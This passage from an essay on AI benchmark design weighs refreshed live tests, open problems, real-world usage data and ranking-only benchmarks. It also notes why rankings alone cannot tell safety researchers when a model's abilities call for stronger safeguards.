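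Live tests that people refresh regularly avoid some of this work, since they need new questions more than new human timings. Their record is mixed, because LiveBench had a very high saturation index despite its updates. People who add questions no harder than last year's have the same problem as a generator that can no longer produce harder ones. It seems more promising for experts to choose the ability to test and write the rules for a valid task, and for models to produce the variations and adjust their difficulty.

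Others would replace constructed tests with unsolved problems or real use. An open problem with a checkable solution has no answer to leak, and solving it is valuable in itself. But a single success or failure is weak evidence of which of two similar models is better, and nobody can repeat the test once the solution is public. Real use has no such ceiling and includes the open-ended work that generators miss, which is why Naam relies on it. Its drawbacks are that developers hold most of the data, each company's staff do different work, and people may give a new model harder tasks as they come to trust it. Success rates could then stay flat while models improved, as they do on a benchmark that keeps resetting to 50%.

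Another option is to use each version of a benchmark only to rank the models that take it. A ranking needs no common scale, so Lewis's objection doesn't apply and the builder can reset the difficulty freely. Rankings are enough for a customer choosing between products, but not for a safety researcher who has to decide whether the best model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, because a model can stay in first place for a year while its abilities grow tenfold.
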